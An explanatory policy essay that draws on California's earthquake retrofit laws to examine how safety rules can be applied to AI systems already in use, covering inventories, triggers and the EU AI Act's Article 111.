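# Retrofitting Safety Requirements onto Deployed AI Systems: Lessons from Earthquake Retrofit Laws

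## Why existing systems are harder to regulate than new ones

Seismic retrofitting means strengthening existing buildings so that they are less likely to collapse in an earthquake. Cities on the west coast of the United States have had to consider it since the 1930s, because they had many occupied buildings that their newer codes would not have allowed. Some of these cities eventually passed retrofit mandates, which are laws that require owners of existing buildings to make changes. More broadly, a retrofit is any change that brings something already in use up to a safety requirement its makers did not have to meet.

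Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar problem. Many of the AI systems in daily use were built piece by piece before any safety requirement applied to them, and the requirements are only now taking effect. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but a later regulation revised several of the dates on which its duties begin, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

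California had a statewide rule for new buildings 53 years before it had one for old buildings. The rules concerned unreinforced masonry (URM), which is brick or block without steel inside it. URM buildings tend to lose walls or collapse when the ground shakes. About a fifth of them collapsed or suffered severe damage in the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and the state legislature passed the Riley Act the same year. According to *URM Bearing Wall Building Seismic Risk Mitigation on the West Coast* (Paxton, Turner and colleagues, 2015), the Act required every city and county to set up a department to regulate construction, and required new buildings to resist a sideways earthquake force of 2% of their design load. Builders could not practicably meet that requirement with plain brick, so the Act in effect ended new URM construction, though not immediately. The California Seismic Safety Commission's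 *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (1995) dates the last new URM building to about 1949.

The Riley Act did not address brick buildings that were already standing. A few cities acted on their own. Los Angeles ordered owners to deal with loose parapets in 1949, and Long Beach passed the country's first ordinance for comprehensive strengthening in 1971. The state commission did not begin to push for legislation until 1977. Its first success was a 1979 law that let cities set a lower standard for old buildings than for new ones, because a workshop of engineers, builders and officials had judged that meeting the full modern code was often unaffordable for an old building. The commission believed that cities were eager to start and that only the code was stopping them. Three cities started programmes between 1979 and 1985, but the commission concluded that the law had motivated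 none of them; one had acted because an earthquake had just damaged its own brick buildings. In 1984 the legislature passed a bill to compel the remaining cities to act, but the governor vetoed it, saying that cities already had the power to do so. Statewide law finally addressed the existing buildings in 1986, when about 25,000 of them, with roughly a million occupants, stood in the zone of highest risk. In the meantime, by the count of Paxton and colleagues, 49 people had died in 1971 when unreinforced masonry buildings at a veterans' hospital collapsed.

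### The case for starting with new construction

California's order of events was typical. Exempting what already exists from a new rule, either permanently or until some event ends the exemption, is usually called grandfathering, and it has little to do with carelessness. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) found it throughout American law, in pollution limits, car safety standards, workplace rules and building codes.

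The most obvious reason is cost. An architect can add steel to a new building's walls on the drawings, but the owner of a finished building has to pay someone to open the walls first. In 1990, the average retrofit of an unreinforced masonry building in California cost about $20 per square foot, or about $200,000 for a building of average size. Retrofitting can also displace the people who live in existing buildings. In Los Angeles, owners often did the work with tenants in place, and the rent increases that followed drove some tenants out. Other cities held back from requiring retrofits because they feared losing their cheap housing altogether. Finally, regulators have poor records of existing buildings. Builders file plans for new buildings before work starts, but in 1995 the California Seismic Safety Commission still complained that little information existed on how many vulnerable buildings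 of each type the state had, or where they were.

A retrofit law can also seem unfair to an owner whose brick building complied with the law when it was built in 1925 and who must now spend $200,000 on it. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) gives the critics' reply that society does not protect investors from falling demand or new technology, so it has no reason to protect them from new laws. Investors who expect protection may also put too much money into harmful activities that are not yet regulated. A California trial court took a similar view in 1984, when it held that Los Angeles could make owners strengthen or demolish their buildings at their own expense. The critics' reply is persuasive against a permanent exemption but much weaker against giving owners time or financial help.

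Stavins's broadest explanation is political. The people who will bear the costs of a rule for new construction don't yet know it, while those who must pay for a retrofit are current owners who know it and can vote. California's owners of unreinforced masonry (URM) buildings were mostly individuals and small businesses, some of them living off the rents. Stavins cites the state's car owners, who in the 1960s defeated requirements to retrofit their vehicles. Established firms may also welcome strict rules for newcomers, since such rules keep competitors out.

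Grandfathering can keep long-lived equipment in use for longer. In Stavins's model, a firm retires a machine at the age T when its maintenance cost, which rises with age, equals the net revenue it brings in: C(T) = NR. Under free competition, a new machine just earns back its purchase price over its life. If a rule makes new machines more expensive but exempts old ones, fewer firms buy, and net revenue per machine has to rise until buying a new one breaks even again. The higher revenue makes old machines worth maintaining for longer, so T rises. If the old machines are also the dirtier ones, a stricter rule for new machines can increase total pollution for some years.

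Stavins expects this problem to be worst for things that wear out slowly, such as buildings. The California commission estimated in 1995 that, barring a major urban earthquake, at least 90% of the state's buildings would still be in use ten years later. AI hardware has a milder version of the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers requiring new AI chips to have a built-in way to verify how people use them, but concedes that chips without one will keep running for a substantial transition period.

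### How AI systems accumulate

Operators replace parts of their AI systems, but the arrangement of those parts tends to last longer, so old systems can still accumulate. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins them. The system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to a language model, lies outside the model, as does a database from which the system looks up documents. An agent, which plans steps and uses tools in pursuit of a goal, counts as a system. An AI pipeline is a chain of models, data sources,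 prompts, ordinary code and outside services that produces a result, and it may run through several organisations.

Fixing a deployed AI system may not fix the model inside it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model it ran on at the time. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the system but could not undo any effect the data may already have had on the model.

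Technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work created later by shortcuts that people take to release software quickly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argued that machine learning is especially prone to it because much of the debt is in the connections between components, which the usual tools for checking code do not cover. The paper predates today's language models and draws on experience rather than measurement, but its list of problems has held up well.

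Deployed AI systems are hard to change partly because their inputs are entangled. A model learns from all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the weight given to every other. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it applies to safety repairs too. Correction cascades add to the problem. A team that needs a slightly different prediction trains a small correcting model on top of the old one, and someone later adds another on top of that. Eventually, improving any single layer can make the whole system perform worse.

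Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, like tenants a landlord doesn't know about. For example, one team writes predictions to a log, and another team, short of time, starts reading the log. Data preparation tends to grow one source at a time into what the Google group called a pipeline jungle, a tangle of scraping, joining and sampling steps that engineers can often test only by running the whole pipeline. Glue code, the ordinary software that carries data into and out of the models, may make up 95% or more of a mature system. Forgotten code can be expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its live system.

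Language models have changed the kind of technical debt more than the amount. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) searched 477 code repositories for comments in which programmers admit to taking a shortcut. These made up 3.95% of comments in software built on language models, 4.10% in older machine-learning software and 3.23% in software with no machine learning. But in the language-model projects, about a fifth of the admissions the study classified were of new types. Most of those concerned things outside the programmer's control, such as a missing feature in another company's model or an unreleased library update. *PromptDebt* (2025) found that the most common debt specific to language models was in the prompts, which developers had to keep revising.

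The first shortcut in a file tends to stay there, which matters to anyone planning a retrofit. Programmers in the language-model projects removed about half of all the shortcuts they had admitted to, but they removed the first one in a file only 4.2% of the time. These figures are uncertain, because when Selvanayagam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 44% of the comments their software had flagged did not describe shortcuts. The language-model projects were also at most about three years old, so some of those first shortcuts may still be removed. But the older machine-learning projects, which had had years longer to remove theirs, had removed only 2.8%.

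Agents add undocumented connections to a system. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) describes what 31 known kinds of AI debt would look like among agents. Undeclared consumers become agents that silently depend on one another's outputs or stored memory. The pipeline jungle becomes a chain of agents that call tools and each other, and glue code becomes the fragile logic that coordinates them. The mapping rests on agreement among the researchers rather than measurement, so it is better used as a list of places to look for problems than as evidence of how often they occur.

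Missing records also make existing systems harder to regulate. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when a system starts to give a different answer to the same input and its users cannot explain why. Nobody may have logged the change, or the log may be in another department or in a form that a doctor has no time to read during an emergency. Meanwhile, users continue to trust the system because of how it behaved before the change.

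Others have drawn the comparison with earthquakes, usually to warn that things should be built properly the first time. Venture in Security's 2023 newsletter post *We have already failed to secure AI* argued that retrofitting old houses costs a great deal and rarely makes them as robust as new ones, and that once AI is in wide use it will be too late to secure it. The point about cost is fair, but "too late" is too strong given the record on buildings. By 1995, the California commission could report that about half of the state's inventoried unreinforced masonry buildings had become significantly less dangerous.

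### The benefits pipeline

An invented example puts these pieces together. A public office decides applications for financial support, and over seven years it acquires the following.

| Added | Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Scoring model | Rates each application for the risk of error or fraud | The vendor that sold it |
| 2022 | Document reader | Extracts names and amounts from payslips and letters | A second vendor; the office adjusts the settings |
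| 2024 | Language model, reached over the internet | Summarises the file for a caseworker | Its provider; the office writes the prompts |
| 2026 | Agent | Gathers the score, the extracts and the summary, and drafts a decision for an official to sign | The office and a contractor |

The office acquired its AI system for drafting benefit decisions through a series of small, sensible purchases, without anyone deciding to build one. No safety requirement applied to any of the purchases at the time. The scoring model was trained on figures that clerks typed in, but since 2022 it has received figures from the document reader, which makes different mistakes. The programmer who wrote the scripts connecting the two has left. Without the office's knowledge, a fraud team in another department copies the scores into its own spreadsheet every night. The provider of the language model updates it on its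 own schedule. Several hundred people a day depend on the result, so the office cannot simply switch the pipeline off while it investigates.

A law to make this pipeline safer would need the same seven parts as a law about brick buildings. It would need an inventory of which systems exist and what they contain, a trigger (the date, change or use that makes the requirement apply to an old system), and a standard for how safe that system has to become. It would also need technical work that can meet that standard, a deadline with an order for owners to comply, and an arrangement for who pays. Lastly, it would need enforcement, including a record of who has complied. Laws that leave out some of these parts can fail. California's 1979 law dealt mainly with the standard, set no deadline and compelled nobody, and hardly any city used it.

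## Inventories: finding the buildings and the AI systems

A city cannot order the owner of a brick building to strengthen it until the city knows the building exists. California's Unreinforced Masonry Building Law of 1986 (the URM Law) therefore first required the 365 cities and counties in the zone of highest earthquake risk to make an inventory of their URM buildings. They also had to set up a programme by 1990 to reduce the danger and report their progress to the California Seismic Safety Commission, which restated these requirements in its 2004 survey. The law recommended that cities compel owners to strengthen their buildings, but left the decision to the cities.

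Most local governments completed their inventories. In mid-1992, two and a half years after the deadline, the California Seismic Safety Commission found 22 inventories still in progress and one city, Maricopa, that had reported nothing. Unfinished inventories fell to 14 by 1995 and six by 2004. By then the inventories listed 25,413 URM buildings, and 82 of the 365 governments had reported having none. The six governments with unfinished inventories had found only 55 buildings between them, so probably few buildings were still missing. The 2004 total includes older figures for many governments, because only 110 of the 283 with URM buildings replied when the commission contacted them that year.

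The legislature could have made the count easier by paying for it. The original bill set aside $5 million to repay local governments. According to the California Seismic Safety Commission's 1995 history of the law, the governor's office objected to paying cities for something it thought they should already have been doing. Legislators first capped claims at $100 per building, then dropped the money and let local governments charge a fee instead. The League of California Cities and the state's building officials had supported the bill, but opposed it after this change. The commission thought the change weakened the law significantly, because the money had been the main incentive to finish on time. At $100 each, counting 25,000 buildings would have cost the state about $2.5 million, while estimates from the 1980s put the cost of the whole effort at $4 billion.

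Building departments had to do this work, and in many small towns they had only one or two people to enforce the entire building code. Few departments knew whom to charge for it. A fee on URM owners would have fallen on people who might soon have to pay for repairs, while a fee on all permit applicants would have made homeowners pay for a programme that did little for them.

### Screening buildings from the street

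Screening usually starts with tax rolls, permit files and old fire-insurance maps, which identify buildings old enough to be suspect. In Los Angeles, that meant those built before 1934. An inspector then walks the street and looks for signs of a solid brick wall. One sign is a row of bricks laid end-on every few rows, which ties the layers of the wall together. Another is a line of metal plates at floor level, where an earlier owner bolted the walls to the floors.

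The Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a handbook for this kind of survey, which it calls rapid visual screening. The inspector identifies the type of building, takes the starting score for that type from a form, and adjusts it for the soil and visible features such as an irregular shape. A final score of S corresponds to an estimated 10⁻ˢ chance of collapse in a rare, severe earthquake, so a score of 1 means one in ten and a score of 2 means one in a hundred. Buildings that score 2 or lower normally go to an engineer for a proper evaluation.

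Inspectors who survey from the street miss some URM buildings and wrongly list others, because plaster can hide brick and brick can hide steel. Anaheim believed in 1988 that its only URM building was already gone, but later surveys found 16. Buena Park listed five buildings and then established that none of them was URM. Barstow removed eight of the 93 buildings on its list, and Lake County found reinforcement in six that it had counted. Several URM buildings that local governments had never listed were discovered only when earthquakes near Joshua Tree exposed them in April 1992, which surprised the people who owned and used them.

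There is good reason to list doubtful cases, because the owner of a sound building listed by mistake only has to pay for an engineer's visit, while missing a dangerous building leaves people at risk. But owners need a way to object. Starting in 1978, Santa Monica recorded notices on the titles of about 240 buildings before it required any strengthening, and angry owners challenged the city's evidence. Los Altos handled the problem better by accepting proof from owners and checking it by inspection. It eventually cleared its whole list after confirming that the walls contained steel.

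### Buildings outside the rules

A city can also lack power over a building it knows is dangerous because the law defines the building type too narrowly. In a bearing-wall building, the brick holds up the floors and roof. In an infill building, a steel or concrete frame supports them and the brick only fills the gaps, though it can still fall on people. The URM bill originally covered only bearing-wall buildings. Stanley Mendes, a structural engineer, testified that it should cover both types, and a committee struck out the word "bearing", which added thousands of buildings.

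Los Angeles had written its own ordinance five years earlier, which required only the owners of bearing-wall buildings to act. By 2004 the city had identified 8,268 buildings that the ordinance covered and another 1,132, with masonry infill, that it did not. Owners of the infill buildings received notices and guidelines for voluntary work, and 11 of those buildings had been retrofitted. Other cities often left infill buildings off their lists, even though state law required cities to include them.

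The exemption for historic buildings was stranger, because cities did not have to inventory these buildings but still had to include them in their programmes for reducing the danger. The commission called this a serious weakness. The legislature had granted the exemption because the city of Monterey did not want to recount old adobe buildings already on historical registers. The state also exempted its own buildings from similar requirements, which annoyed nearly all the local governments.

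### Government registers of AI

An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their AI, and Congress wrote the duty into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises the agencies for the president, decides what goes on the list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines each entry as a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to do its work. Agencies must list use cases at every stage from planning to retirement, including those that involve AI built by contractors or AI inside other software. If they are unsure whether to report a use case, they should report it.

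However, the exclusions are large. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories, and most research is exempt. For 20 common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, an agency only has to confirm that it uses the software that way. OMB considered it impractical to require a separate entry for every such tool.

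US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. The percentages differ because the first is based on a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second apparently on 2,133, the total given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Some of the increase probably came from clearer instructions about what to report, so neither percentage measures only the growth in AI use.

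The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the AI list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, with what the IRS actually had. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 126 active use cases in June 2025. The IRS had started 43 use cases before it published its first list in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, which it listed in June 2025. Officials also said the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, but the auditors found none of them on the list.

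The public list was even less complete. In December 2024, the IRS's public list included only 49 of the 107 use cases on its internal one, because the rules let agencies withhold sensitive uses and some research. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since disclosing how the IRS detects fraud could help people evade detection. But outside researchers who relied on the public list would have missed more than half of the agency's known AI uses.

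An agency can also fail to file an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit published in May, found that the Small Business Administration did not release its first inventory until March 2026. Officials could not say why there had been no earlier ones, because the staff responsible had changed and had left few records. The inventory contained seven use cases, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 to correct their inventories.

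The federal list also has a version of the bearing-wall problem. Agencies have to give extra information about their riskiest uses, and must stop those that lack the required safeguards. In 2024 this category included AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. In 2025 it was narrowed to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the category, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact, but more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about risk.

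The United Kingdom asks for more detail on fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe a tool's purpose, data and supplier, and the part staff play in its decisions. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but in January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee could find only 33 published records. With so few, a reader could not tell whether a department with no records had no such tools or had not written them up. The register has grown since.

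The European Union's AI Act sets up a database of products, in which providers must register high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private companies need not. The rules that make these systems high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no meaningful count yet. Even after that date, most systems already on the market will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Like a file of building permits, the database will therefore record new systems better than old ones.

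A provider can also decide that its system, although in a sensitive use, does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Such a system is exempt from the high-risk requirements but must still be registered in the database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that duty but removed two of the nine items on the form: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. Providers must still write down their full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it, but everyone else will see only which exemption a provider has claimed. It is as if Los Altos had published owners' claims that their walls contained steel, but not the proof. This is a serious gap unless the authorities regularly check the assessments.

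### What makes AI hard to count

Two competent inspectors are more likely to disagree about what counts as one AI system than about what counts as one building. An official could reasonably enter the benefits pipeline from the first section as one use case, because it serves one purpose, or as four, because the office acquired its four parts separately. The GAO audit shows that the IRS allows a single use case to contain several models and has sometimes split one entry into several after a second look. The number of entries may therefore rise only because someone has divided up the old ones.

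The definition of AI changes too. Federal guidance directed agencies to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, and dropped that instruction in 2024. A regression is a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, and many scoring models are just regressions. If the pipeline's 2019 model were one of them, it could have been listed in 2023 and left off in 2024 while continuing to score the same applicants.

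The federal template has one field for the date a use case became operational, but the benefits pipeline has four such dates, from 2019 to 2026. A retrofit law that exempted systems older than a certain date could cover the pipeline or exempt it, depending on which date the official entered.

AI can also arrive inside software that an organisation already owns. If a supplier adds a summarising feature to an office program in a routine update, there is no new purchase for the purchasing department to notice. Brick buildings do not appear in this way. OMB's instruction to list embedded AI is sensible, but an agency can follow it only if suppliers announce what they have added. The short form for common uses could also lead an agency to miss a high-impact use. The pipeline's language model summarises documents and its agent writes first drafts, and both activities are on OMB's list of 20. The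 rules would still require a separate entry if the use were high-impact, but someone would have to notice that an ordinary drafting tool was now helping to decide who receives money.

Unapproved use by staff is even harder to find. A caseworker who pastes a difficult letter into a free chatbot on a personal phone leaves no invoice and no trace on the office network. The manager can ask, but staff are unlikely to answer honestly if they expect punishment. To get a full list, an office probably has to promise not to discipline anyone for what they report during the inventory.

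Even a correct list goes out of date quickly when a system includes an agent. The pipeline's agent might call an address-checking service for one application and a translation service for the next, and either service may run its own AI models. The inventory would therefore have to record which services the agent is permitted to call, and someone would have to compare that record with logs of its actual calls. Similar logs could reveal undeclared consumers, such as the fraud team that copies the scores.

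### Estimating what the lists miss

An organisation can estimate how many systems it has failed to find by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many fish they have never caught.

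Suppose that an office's purchasing records show 80 AI systems, its network logs show 60, and 30 systems appear in both. The logs therefore caught 30 of the 80 purchased systems, or 37.5%. If the logs are equally good at catching all the other systems, then the 60 systems in the logs are also 37.5% of the total, and the total is 60 ÷ 0.375 = 160. In general, with n₁ systems on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

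N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 80 × 60 / 30 = 160

Together, the two lists contain 80 + 60 − 30 = 110 different systems, so about 50 of the estimated 160 are on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 190.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a system no more or less likely to be on the other. Purchasing records and network logs are not independent, because a large cloud service that the IT department bought centrally will probably show up in both, while a free tool on one person's laptop may show up in neither. This makes the overlap m larger than it would be by chance, and because m is the denominator, the estimate comes out too low.

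The table below shows an office with 200 systems, half easy to find and half obscure. Within each half, the two lists are independent.

| Systems | True number | In purchasing records | In network logs | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 70 | 40 | 28 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The totals are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 160. But this office has 200 systems, and 90 of them are on neither list, compared with 50 in the first example. No one could detect the difference from the two lists. The estimate falls even further short when there are systems that neither source could ever detect, such as the chatbot on the caseworker's phone.

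Other errors push the estimate up. If purchasing staff record a system under the supplier's name and network staff record it under a web address, nobody may notice that it is the same system. Missing five of the 30 matches would raise the estimate from 160 to 192. An office should match its lists carefully before it trusts the estimate. If the same kinds of systems tend to appear in both lists, it should then treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

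A third source can help test this. Suppose the office surveys a random sample of its staff and learns of 40 systems, and the survey is equally likely to pick up any system. If the true total is 160, about 12 or 13 of the 40 should be on neither of the earlier lists. If the total is 200, about 18 should be. If the survey does find 18 new systems, the office would have good reason to keep looking.

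## Triggers: which old systems must comply, and when

A city learns from an inventory which brick buildings it has, but their owners don't have to do anything until a trigger applies. Paxton and colleagues call a programme active if it requires owners to act, normally by a set date, and passive if it requires action only after an event such as a renovation or a change in the building's use.

Requiring retrofits only when a building changes has advantages. When an owner renovates, the walls are already open, the builders are on site, and the owner evidently has money to spend. The city also doesn't have to decide which owners go first. This approach is easier politically, too. In 1973 Seattle passed ordinances requiring the retrofit of every unreinforced masonry building, but soon repealed them because of public opposition and administrative difficulties. It later required full upgrades only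 when a building's use or occupancy changed.

### Passive programmes for brick buildings

Between 1990 and 2007, owners fully upgraded about 5% of Seattle's unreinforced masonry buildings and demolished another 7%. At that pace, it would take about 140 years to upgrade or demolish all of them. Paxton and colleagues think the retrofit rate in Portland, Oregon, was similar.

Portland used numerical thresholds. An owner who replaced half or more of a roof had to brace the parapets and anchor them to the roof. A renovation that cost more than $30 per square foot, or $40 in a single-storey building, could also trigger strengthening. Such thresholds are easy to apply but also easy to avoid. An owner planning a renovation at $35 per square foot in a multi-storey building can trim it to $29, or spread the work over several years unless the city adds up successive jobs.

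Tacoma, Washington, required owners to brace parapets when they re-roofed more than a quarter of the roof. But re-roofing typically needed no building permit, so the city could easily miss it. A stronger 1965 law, passed months after an earthquake, also allowed the city to order repairs to dangerous parapets and outside walls. In practice this programme was passive rather than active, because the city enforced the law only when a building was under renovation.

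Napa, California, is the most useful case because it tried both approaches. For three decades the city required upgrades when buildings were renovated or changed occupancy, and officials enforced this fairly strictly. By 2003 owners had strengthened 11 of the 46 buildings on the city's list. In 2006 the city ordered all owners to strengthen their buildings within three years. By the time of the August 2014 earthquake, owners had strengthened or demolished all but four of 54 buildings. Inspectors declared all four unsafe after the earthquake, and two had partly collapsed. The 2003 figure is probably a little low, because the city had dropped some early retrofits from its list. But even if the eight additional buildings in the later count were all early retrofits, the earlier policy would have reached only 19 of 54.

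### Article 111 of the AI Act

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act applies both kinds of trigger to existing systems. The EU amended the article in July 2026, rewriting its second paragraph and adding a fourth.

| Paragraph | Older systems it covers | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records, in service before 2 August 2027 | A date: 31 December 2030 |
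| 2, first sentence | High-risk systems on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply | A significant change in design after the rules apply |
| 2, second sentence | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | A date: 2 August 2030, even without any change |
| 3 | General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, on the market before 2 August 2025 | A date: 2 August 2027 |
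| 4 | Systems that generate audio, images, video or text, on the market before 2 August 2026 | A date: 2 December 2026, for marking their output |

Paragraph 2 matters most for systems that an office or company has built up over the years. Under the original Act, a high-risk system counted as old if it was on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment moved this cut-off to the new start date of the high-risk rules, which the EU had postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gave providers 16 or 24 more months to release systems that will count as old. The 2030 deadline for public authorities did not move, so for listed uses the gap between the cut-off and that deadline shrank from four years to two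 years and eight months.

According to the preamble to the amendment, it is also enough for a single unit to be on the market by the cut-off. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can still sell copies to new customers in 2035 without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. The equivalent in California would have been to let builders keep putting up plain brick buildings after 1933 if they reused drawings from before.

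The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans outright. A ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to both old and new systems.

### The marking deadline of 2 December 2026

Paragraph 4 set the earliest of these deadlines. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. They had to do so from 2 August 2026 for new systems and four months later for older ones. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the provider of an older chatbot received the extra time only for the marking. The provider still had to ensure from August that people knew they were talking to a machine. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that nobody has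 to label content generated before August.

The deadline was not extended again. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), published in Poland, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) both reported that day that the duty had taken effect. Some large providers had announced their plans well before. In August, Anthropic explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026). In October, Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026) reported OpenAI's plan for output generated in the EU. The plan included code, although the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty. It is too early to know how many smaller providers complied or how well the marks work.

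Marking was probably among the easier things to require of an old system. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add the mark once, for every user, without reconsidering what the system is for. Marking resembles the parapet rule Los Angeles adopted in 1949, which dealt with one hazard and left the rest of the building for later. The high-risk requirements affect much more of a system's design, so success with marking would be weak evidence of how hard those will be to meet.

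### The incentive to leave a system alone

If an exemption ends when a system is significantly changed, its provider has a reason to avoid such changes. Critics see a loophole that rewards companies for freezing a system or rushing it to market before the cut-off. Freezing can also be harmful, and Ferrario and Hatherley argue that stopping updates is not a workable policy because a system fits its surroundings less well as they change. A credit model that nobody retrains, for example, will keep scoring applicants using incomes and prices from the year it was built.

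A provider or user might also choose the kind of change that looks smallest. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts this tactic under a related rule, which makes an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system take on the provider's duties. The organisation might adjust the model's prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that the system has not really changed, even if the effect is the same. The same reasoning applies to Article 111.

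The arguments for the exemption are legal certainty and cost. The Act's original preamble says that operators need time to adapt and that people should be able to keep using existing systems without disruption. A hospital may have lawfully bought a system from a company that has since closed, and perhaps nobody can reconstruct how that company trained it. As with brick buildings, these problems justify extra time better than they justify the permanent exemption that paragraph 2 gives a private company if it leaves the design unchanged.

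The US Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress tightened in 1977, required strict pollution controls on new power plants and factories. An existing plant had to meet these standards only if its owner modified it in a way that increased emissions. Until then, it had to meet only state limits, which were often much looser.

The exemption did change owners' behavior. In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue studied 44 private electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that stricter rules for new plants had significantly slowed the replacement of old ones. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram found that when the government began to enforce the modification rule more strictly, owners of coal plants that risked losing their exemption cut their capital spending. But neither study found a clear effect on emissions.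 The critics therefore have good evidence that such exemptions discourage investment, but weaker evidence that they increase pollution, a possibility Stavins's model allows.

The rule also produced long arguments about what counted as a modification, because routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not. In the 1980s a Wisconsin utility planned to replace worn-out steam drums and air heaters at its Port Washington coal plant, some of which dated from 1935, so that it could run until 2010. The utility called this work routine. The Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, and in 1990 a federal appeals court sided with the agency on that point after weighing the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. In 2003 the agency tried to settle such disputes by counting the replacement of parts with equivalent ones as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of a new unit.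 A court struck that rule down in 2006 because Congress had written "any physical change" into the Act.

A trigger based on dates eventually did more to reduce emissions from the old plants. In 1990 Congress capped the power industry's sulphur dioxide emissions, starting with 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 1995 and adding most of the others in 2000. Owners could trade allowances under the cap, but they could not avoid it by leaving their equipment unchanged. The industry's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about a third between 1990 and 2005, partly because low-sulphur coal became cheaper.

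### When small updates add up

Article 111 does not define a "significant change", but the Act's original preamble treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change, made after a system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the pre-sale check that a system meets the requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with the main high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Sun and colleagues note that it remains uncertain how much change is enough.

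The definition works poorly for the systems that Article 111 exempts. An old system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of which changes its provider foresaw. Read literally, the definition makes every change to such a system unforeseen. Nor has anyone established that the system complied, so it is hard to say whether a change has affected its compliance. A new purpose is easier to recognise, and the original preamble also counts it as a significant change, although Article 111 itself mentions only design.

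The Commission's general guide to product rules has a test that depends less on an earlier assessment under the Act. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, set out its three conditions for when a software change creates a new product:

- The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
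- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The test is not binding. Nannini and colleagues point out that it was written for separate updates, such as new firmware for a device. An agent's behaviour can shift gradually as it accumulates memory, without anyone releasing a new version.

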